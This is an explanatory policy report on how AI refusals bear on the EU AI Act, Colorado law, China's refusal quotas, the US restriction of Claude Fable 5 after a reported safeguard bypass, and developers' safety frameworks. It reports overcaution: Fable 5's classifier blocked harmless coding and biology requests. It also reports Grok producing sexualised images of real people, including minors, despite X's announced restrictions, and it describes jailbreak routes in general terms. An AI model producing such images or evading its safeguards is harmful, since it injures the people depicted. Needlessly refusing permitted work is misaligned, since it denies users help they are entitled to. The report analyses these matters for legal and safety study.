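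Version 3 was already high-risk when the retailer bought it. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the software firm should remain the provider and the retailer should be a deployer. But providers classify their own systems, and the firm may have wrongly decided that its terms of service kept version 3 out of the high-risk category. It might then argue that nobody had classified the system as high-risk and that the retailer changed the system's purpose. An authority should reject this argument, because otherwise a provider could pass its duties to its customers by misclassifying its system.

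In Version 2, the two companies would dispute which of them is the provider. The retailer would cite the slogan about any business task and argue under paragraph 12 that the assistant was high-risk from the start. The firm would cite its terms and the refusal that the retailer had to defeat. Good records of how the refusal performed could help settle the question.

An assistant that refuses to rank people can also become part of a high-risk system. The retailer might use it to pull work histories from CVs and send them to a second AI tool for scoring. In paragraph 75, the European Commission treats AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The assistant might qualify for an exemption on its own, but not as part of that combination.

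The original provider still has obligations when a customer takes over its role. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the July amendments specify the information, technical access and assistance it must give the new provider. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Has the Commission adopted the final guidelines?

*EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a page by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. It also reports that the Commission promised to reflect the feedback in a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500 found on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version, and it appears not to have done so by early December. Paragraph 12 therefore remains as the Commission drafted it in May.

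Two days after the draft came out, Smith (2026) pointed out in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that paragraph 12 changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. DLA Piper describes the paragraph as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which "may set a high bar" for providers that want to exclude those purposes.

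That description is fair, but providers can avoid the presumption more easily than the compute presumption for systemic-risk models, because they can rewrite a website but can't undo a training run. Excluding uses is commercially difficult, though, because the main attraction of a general assistant is that it can do almost anything. If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, it could help providers by explaining how much detail an exclusion needs and whether a tested refusal counts in its favour.

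According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. They were originally due in August 2026. Legal 500 notes that the new date is fixed and doesn't depend on technical standards being ready.

Systems on the market before that date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Assistants change often, so many providers may not keep this exemption for long. Removing one line from a system prompt would probably not count as a significant design change, but redesigning the assistant as a recruitment tool probably would.

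Paragraph 13 makes the provider responsible for classifying its system, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. For an assistant built on its provider's own model, the July amendments generally give this supervisory role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission, which wrote paragraph 12, would then also apply it to products such as ChatGPT.

### Colorado's exemption for conversational tools

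Colorado's SB 24-205, as passed in 2024, gave an acceptable-use policy a more explicit role. The law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI. It defined a system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or loan, or was a substantial factor in one. It exempted technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations and answer questions, provided that a policy prohibited generating discriminatory or harmful content. Colorado changed the law in 2026, so the 2024 wording is an example of how to draft an exemption, not a guide to the state's current rules.

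The exemption did not require the policy to exclude hiring or the software to refuse any requests. However, it did not apply if the tool, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so a company could not rely on its policy once an employer was using the chatbot to choose staff.

This would have reversed some of the results in the table. Version 3, which is advertised for hiring but reliably refuses to evaluate applicants, would normally have stayed out of Colorado's high-risk category because it wouldn't contribute to the hiring decision. Version 6 would have entered the category as soon as an employer relied on its rankings, regardless of what uses its documents excluded. A working refusal could therefore have kept a system out of the category by preventing the high-risk use.

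## When do refusals decide whether a system is prohibited?

Refusals can decide whether an image generator is legal in the EU, as long as its provider doesn't intend it to make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans, and since 2 December 2026 it has covered systems that produce either kind of material. If a general image tool could foreseeably produce such material, its provider needs safeguards that reliably prevent it.

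Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular use of their likeness. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Its only exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime.

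Both bans apply to AI systems, so the provider is whoever markets the finished product. For Grok, the assistant on the social network X, the provider is xAI, which also developed the model. For a photo editor that runs on someone else's model, the provider is the application developer. The application developer can count refusals that the model developer trained into the model as safeguards, because the legal test depends on which safeguards the system has, regardless of who built them.

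### How Grok led to the ban

In early 2026, users of X got Grok to undress people in photos. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, some of minors, while Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) refers to millions of sexually explicit ones. Part of the gap may come from whether a count includes people in underwear or bikinis.

X first limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, who were easier to trace but could still make the same pictures. In mid-January, X said it had blocked Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Reuters reporters tested Grok again later that month and still got sexualised images from most of their prompts, even when they told Grok that the person shown had not agreed.

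In January, the European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened investigations. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In a joint statement covered by Biometric Update's *europe formalizes concerns about genai enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, 61 privacy authorities expressed concern about image generators built into widely accessible social media platforms.

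Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly nude people if their intimate parts stay hidden and they aren't engaged in sexually explicit activity. Many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry would therefore fall outside point (ba), although other laws may still apply to them. X's announced restriction was broader than the ban in this respect, but the Reuters tests suggest that it often failed.

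### What Article 5 requires and what the recital adds

Article 5(1a), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, prohibits a provider from releasing a system in two cases, one of which is when the system's intended purpose is to produce the banned material. An app sold for undressing strangers in photos is illegal even if it refuses nine out of ten photos, because the article has no safeguards test for such products.

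An app for adults who want intimate pictures of themselves can be legal, since point (ba) allows such pictures with consent. Its provider is expected to have a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. The useful refusal here stops the app until the person in the photo has agreed.

The other case concerns products with a different purpose, such as general image generators. Article 5(1a) prohibits such a product if it meets two conditions. First, its design, training, capabilities or features make the banned output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Second, it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct observed or reported misuse.

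Much of the detail on safeguards is in recital 12 of the amending regulation. Recitals give the legislators' reasons. They aren't binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online copy of the recitals.

| Part of the test | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Ban on systems intended for the material | Article 5(1a) |
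| Foreseeable and reproducible output, without significant technical modification | Article 5(1a) |
| Reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output | Article 5(1a) |
| Account taken of foreseeable misuse | Article 5(1a) |
| Correction of observed or reported misuse | Article 5(1a) |
| Refusal training and other examples of safeguards | Recital 12 only |
| "Adequate" means state of the art, with a demonstrable effect | Recital 12 only |
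| Express mention of users circumventing the safeguards | Recital 12 only |
| Corrections that suit the way the provider released the system | Recital 12 only |

The safeguards test is therefore law, but the statement that refusal training can help meet it is only guidance. The distinction probably makes little practical difference, because "technical safety measures" would naturally include refusals.

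A difference in wording between the article and the recital could matter more. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital requires only that they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a filter missed a few requests in a thousand, the provider would rely on the recital and a victim would rely on the article. No image filter is perfect, so if a court read the article as requiring perfection, nearly every capable generator would be banned. The recital's standard is more workable, but it doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

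Refusals might also affect the first condition. "Training" is among the features that can make the output foreseeable and reproducible, and a provider could argue that its refusal training has made such images too rare for anyone to reproduce. If that were right, the provider would never need to prove that its safeguards were adequate. An authority could answer that the output is reproducible if a single prompt produces such an image every time.

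### Which safeguards count?

Recital 12's examples include both cleaning the training data so that the model doesn't learn to make such pictures and training the model to refuse requests for them. It therefore matters little here whether a model lacks an ability or withholds it, whereas the Commission rejects mitigations as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk class.

Other examples work while someone is using the product. Runtime prompt guardrails check a request as it comes in, and content classifiers can check the finished picture before the user sees it. If a guardrail misses an innocent-sounding request that produces a nude image, a classifier can still block the image. The recital also mentions safe prompt design and output controls.

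The remaining examples are usage restrictions, abuse detection and notice-and-action mechanisms. Abuse detection can find a customer who tries forty wordings of a request in an hour. A notice-and-action mechanism lets a person who finds a fake nude of herself report it and get the provider to act. The recital says safeguards "could include" these measures, so a provider doesn't need all of them.

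The measures a provider chooses must be reasonable for its system, match the state of the art and demonstrably work. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't involve significant technical modification. Rewording a request or spreading it over several small edits is plainly foreseeable. Retraining a model to remove its refusals is more likely to count as significant technical modification, a question that matters most for open-weight models.

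"Reasonable" and "state of the art" could conflict for a small company. A two-person firm can't afford Google's filters and might call a simpler one reasonable for its product. But if its app digitally undresses someone in a photo, that person is harmed as much as if a large company's app had done it. The firm could often use a larger supplier's model and classifier, which makes cost a less convincing excuse.

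Evidence about point (bb) is hard to gather because a tester who tries to produce child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime. Recital 13 treats red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a legitimate way to check compliance, but the exception depends on a defence under national law, which a provider would need to check first. The provider can limit this legal risk by testing whether its guardrails block a request and stopping before the model generates anything.

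### Three image generators

Suppose three firms each sell an image editor built on another company's model. A user uploads a photo and types the change they want, such as a new background. All three models can produce realistic nudity, and none of the firms advertises this. Each firm is an application developer and the provider of its editor.

The first firm has no safeguards. A user uploads a picture of a colleague, asks the editor to remove her clothes, and gets a realistic result. The next user gets the same result with the same words. The output is foreseeable and reproducible, so the ban applies, even if nearly all customers only edit holiday photos and the firm never intended this use.

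The firm might have a defence if its editor produced only cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, because point (ba) covers only realistic material. A realistic body in an absurd setting would still count, because under Recital 12 the test is how credible the person's face, voice or body is, regardless of how realistic the scene is.

The second firm's terms of use prohibit sexual deepfakes, but its editor makes them on request. William Fry expects that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. This seems right, because the terms don't stop a user who ignores them. Closing accounts after complaints would help correct misuse, but the article also requires safeguards that prevent it.

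A written exclusion therefore has much less effect on whether a system is prohibited than on whether it is high-risk. If a provider's documents clearly rule out deepfakes and its product makes them anyway, the product is probably illegal.

The third firm's editor is probably legal. It combines trained refusals with a guardrail on requests and a classifier on finished images. Before release, the firm tests it with 10,000 attempts, including slang, other languages and requests split into harmless-looking steps, and 20 succeed. The firm fixes the weaknesses it found, keeps the results, and blocks new workarounds within days of hearing about them.

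The firm still faces some risk, because neither the article nor the recital gives a permitted failure rate. Twenty successes in 10,000 attempts is 0.2%, and at that rate a million similar attempts would produce 2,000 images. An authority could also find that the firm had fallen behind the state of the art if competitors had cut their failure rates to 0.02%.

Suppose someone then posts a new jailbreak on a forum, and the firm leaves it working for six months. The model and its filters have not changed since release, but the firm no longer corrects reported misuse, so it probably breaks the ban. The firm could object that the Act defines "placing on the market" as the *first* time a provider makes a system available, when the safeguards were still good. Under that reading, the duty to correct misuse would almost never apply, since people can normally report misuse only after release.

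The law treats the firms' customers separately. The ban covers deployers only if they use the system for the purpose of making the banned material, so accidental output doesn't count. A company that uses the first editor only for holiday brochures doesn't break the ban. A company does break it if it gets around the third editor's refusals in order to make a sexual deepfake. Private individuals acting for personal reasons mostly fall under national criminal law instead.

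The third firm could make its editor even safer by refusing every picture that shows skin, but this would block swimwear shops and doctors. Recital 12 protects uses such as virtual try-on tools and medical simulations where no intimate parts are exposed or the person has consented. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, raised a similar concern before the law passed. In *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), it welcomed the planned ban as a protection for victims, most of whom are women, but wanted careful drafting so that the ban wouldn't reach legitimate uses.

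The Act gives a provider a much stronger reason to refuse too often than too rarely. It penalizes providers whose systems make the banned images, but has no matching penalty for refusing a legitimate medical drawing. But customers may leave an editor that refuses too much, which gives the provider a commercial reason to be more precise.

### Guidance and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small nudification app with a turnover of €1 million therefore faces at most €70,000. The fines should worry xAI or Google far more than the small companies that set out to make these images, so stopping those companies will depend largely on whether authorities and app stores can get the apps taken down.

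Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban should at least force large companies to think more about protective measures. That is realistic, because a large company has reason to keep its test results and fix failures, but the operator of a nudification site outside the EU may ignore the law.

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises most systems that run on a model from their own provider or its corporate group, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. It should therefore supervise Grok on X, while national authorities would generally supervise the three editors. For a system within such a platform, the starting point under recital 32 is the platform's DSA risk assessments and audits, but the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act.

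The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, which gives victims another route if a national regulator is slow.

On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they had done to stop nudification apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The requests were made under the DSA, so they concern how people find the apps, not whether any generator's refusals work. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes that such a request can lead to an investigation but doesn't establish a breach. No authority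 appears to have fined a provider in the first days of the new bans.

AlgorithmWatch also calls for enforcement against platforms in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*. It wants the Commission to act faster and impose substantial fines on platforms that neglect their duties. It also wants someone to examine whether victims should get compensation when such content spreads and platforms don't remove it quickly enough. These measures would help where refusals have already failed.

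The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on the same day and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version would be most useful if it explained how an authority should judge "reliably prevent", for example by describing acceptable tests. A single maximum failure rate would be easy to apply but would soon be outdated as filters and jailbreaks improve.

The Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited practices, from February 2025, predate the deepfake bans, and DLA Piper (2025) describes them as non-binding. In them, the Commission already expected providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to exclude those uses in their terms.

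Under the older bans, such as the one on manipulative AI, a safeguard helps if it stops the system from doing what Article 5 prohibits. But their wording doesn't give providers a defence for having adequate safeguards. The new bans do provide that defence for systems with another intended purpose, so a provider with such safeguards can comply even if its product occasionally makes a banned image.

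### China's refusal quotas

China sets numerical thresholds for refusals, while the EU uses the word "reliably". TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, covers generative AI services offered to the public. It calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first bank and no more than 5% of those sampled from the second. The questions to refuse include political ones, so the test measures compliance with censorship as well as safety.

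A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so it isn't binding on its own. However, many public services must register with the authorities before launch, and the authorities use these security assessments to decide whether to accept a registration. Refusals can therefore help determine whether a company may offer a service, much as they can under the EU's deepfake ban.

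A quota gives companies a clear target, but a 95% refusal rate would be far too low for sexual deepfakes, because a million attempts would still produce 50,000 images. A company can also train its model on questions like those in the test without making it much better at resisting jailbreaks. The EU's standard is harder to measure, but it accounts for foreseeable circumvention and the provider's response to failures.

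The EU ban has no equivalent of China's cap on unnecessary refusals. A model that refused everything would pass the first Chinese test but exceed this cap. In the EU, an image editor that refused every photo of a person would comply with the ban, even if that made it useless to a hospital or a clothes shop.

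## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5?

Under China's quotas, a company knows before launch how often its model must refuse. The US government had set no comparable standard when it restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic, the model developer, switched Fable 5 off worldwide that evening, including for application developers that had built products on it.

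The case is close to a natural experiment because Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 are the same model, and Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government should have treated the two alike if it cared only about capability, but it had a reason to be more lenient with Fable 5 if it also considered refusals, as long as they worked.

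The experiment is flawed, though, because the two versions also went to different customers. A government that lets a power company use Mythos 5 may trust the company more than the safeguards.

### From the release to the order

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass within days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account comes from unnamed sources, who also said Jassy was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

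The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, and didn't explain the threat. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, but a source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

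Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived shortly after 5 p.m., required a licence before any foreign person could use either version anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Steptoe explains that export law treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

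Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to control items that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion in the letter, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

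Neither ground mentions refusals, but refusals can affect the risk of diversion, because a Chinese intelligence officer with a Fable 5 account is less of a threat if the safeguards work. The American test is therefore closer to a test of residual risk than the EU's test for systemic-risk models is.

It is uncertain whether export law covers remote use of a model. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Fable 5's users sent requests to a server and received answers, but never received the model's parameters.

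### What did the bypass give the researchers?

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company reviewed Amazon's report and says that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, describes the flaws the company had seen demonstrated as minor, relatively simple and already known.

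Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

Officials described something much more serious to Fox Business, a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced version. The article includes no test results to support this. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the research and sided with Anthropic. She argues in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the researchers got only the kind of help that people defending software need every day. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report.

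The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have produced. A far stronger model will also be able to exploit a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit, so we can't tell from that result how much of the stronger model's ability the bypass made available. A better test would use the bypass on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

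Anthropic also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of cyberattack help. It said the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before launch. The company still expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

The other parties have disclosed very little. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's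 AI testing centre.

CAISI's opinion is available only through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because the original safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. CAISI could still have thought that strong safeguards left too much risk in a model this capable, but outsiders can't tell without its findings.

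### Should a narrow bypass lead to a recall?

The government's best argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept the public from using Fable 5's dangerous abilities. If American researchers could get past those safeguards in days, foreign adversaries might do the same. Nobody knows on the first day how far a bypass extends, so there is a case for restricting the model first and testing afterwards.

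An administration official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Scoop*, 2026). Steptoe notes that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, shared the administration's concern.

Anthropic responded that a recall should depend on what a bypass adds to the tools attackers already have. If Kimi K2.7 gives the same help, recalling Fable 5 doesn't hinder attackers, but it does deprive a hospital's security team of a good way to find the hospital's weaknesses. The company also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every current model has some.

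Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, agrees that no developer can currently meet a jailbreak-proof standard. He warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that rules assuming perfect technical control may leave no room for useful frontier models.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic was in an uncomfortable position because, after months of warning how dangerous its new models were, it had to argue that models already on the market could do similar things. Both claims can be true if the bypass did not unlock the dangerous abilities, but officials had good reason not to take the company's word for that.

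A short pause to try the bypass on harder problems would have been reasonable. A 90-minute deadline without details, if Anthropic's source described it correctly, is much harder to defend, because a company can't investigate a problem that nobody has explained to it. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline also weakened once Anthropic could show that weaker models gave the same results. Only undisclosed evidence of a broader failure would justify the full 18 days of controls.

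### The new classifier and its false alarms

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

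The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Suppose programmers send a million harmless requests a day and attackers send 100 dangerous ones. If a stricter setting blocks another 1% of the harmless requests, it blocks 10,000 of them to stop at most 100 attacks. That may be worth it if one of the attacks would have shut down a hospital, but not if all 100 attackers could get the same help from another model. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of additional harmless requests blocked, so outsiders can't calculate the real ratio.

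Fable 5 was already restrictive before the order. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and had made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On launch day, security workers joked that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users found coding more restricted and complained that it wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The article comes from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, discloses in it that he sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms and later reported far fewer blocks with Fable 5.2.

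The safety margin also helps explain why the two sides saw the bypass differently. In Anthropic's account, the researchers got Fable 5 to do a task inside the margin, which the model blocks only as a precaution. A developer with a narrower margin would have allowed the task, and there would have been no bypass to report. If any bypass can lead to a recall, a developer can reduce that risk by making its model refuse less. Regulators can avoid creating this incentive by considering how harmful the unlocked task is. Assessing that harm is one purpose of the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

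### Why did the controls end?

The government relaxed the controls in two steps, starting with the version that had fewer safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons; Anthropic disables it worldwide | Same |
| 26 June | Still restricted | Approved organisations and their foreign staff no longer need a licence |
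| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Public access returns, with the new classifier | Access restored for approved organisations; wider access still under discussion |

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He is unlikely to have meant mainly refusals, because Mythos 5 refuses fewer requests than Fable 5, which stayed offline. He approved particular customers and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

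Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions. He based the decision on Anthropic's commitments, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

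The new classifier probably helped get the restrictions lifted, since Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But the published quotations from his letter don't mention the classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic built the classifier for Fable 5, so it doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence.

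The better evidence that refusals mattered is how the government's treatment of Fable 5 changed. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times about the planned public release, and the government did not object. Three days after the release, officials had heard that the safeguards could fail and restricted the model, although its parameters had not changed. They let the public use it again after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

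Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier fight over military use of Anthropic's models, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. They also cite reporting by The Washington Post that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved it, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The bypass may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

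Capability mattered too. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level of capability, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. No public report of a jailbreak seems to have prompted that request. Working refusals may therefore not be enough to keep a very capable model free of restrictions, though a reported failure may make the restrictions harsher.

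The order is weak evidence for any general rule about refusals. Lutnick restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have fewer safeguards, so the failed safeguard in Fable 5 is not clearly the reason for the order. He also didn't say how reliable the safeguards would have to be for either version to avoid controls.

### Did a general rule follow?

Four House members almost immediately requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. Their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Anthropic's defence centred on the claim that they did.

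Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The government withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, so the court may never decide whether export law covers remote use of a model.

At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models. In the meantime, he pointed to the June executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Fable directive imposed the mandatory pre-clearance that the executive order had ruled out.

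In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office still described the national security concern behind the June directive as undisclosed, and the settlement as negotiated "outside of public view". According to Baran, Lutnick has kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. A new jailbreak could presumably count as a change in circumstances, but the department has not told Anthropic's customers how serious it would have to be.

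## Do developers count refusals when they classify their own models?

Model developers, meaning the companies that train the models, generally leave refusals out when they classify their own models. They count refusals afterwards, when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Unlike the US government in the Fable 5 case, the leading developers have written down how they decide this, although their documents are also vague in places. Application developers take no part in either decision.

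### How OpenAI classifies and releases a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can carry out attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

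To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. It tests with the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, which it may have to make separately. If the company plans to release the parameters, it should also try retraining the model, because attackers could. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people may find better ways to use the model after its release.

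If a public model completed 4 of 100 exploit-writing tasks and refused the other 96, while a variant without refusals completed 80, OpenAI would base its classification on the variant's result.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and decides whether the model has reached the level.

Refusals start to count when the group assesses the safeguards. OpenAI may release a model rated High only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development.

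Staff put their evidence in a Safeguards Report, which also assesses the residual risk. They can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch those users in time, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. A model with poor refusals could therefore pass if only a few vetted people can use it.

OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, but its framework sets no general pass mark for refusals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the framework for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. The criticism is fair, because outsiders can't tell from the framework what a company has to achieve, whereas they can from China's quotas.

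### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to follow the same order explicitly. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold once a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, was in place. Refusals could help a model qualify only in the second case.

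Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and a large part of the policy now concerns Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), these reports quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Refusals can affect a Risk Report's conclusion because a model's actual risk depends on its safeguards, but the policy's thresholds still describe abilities.

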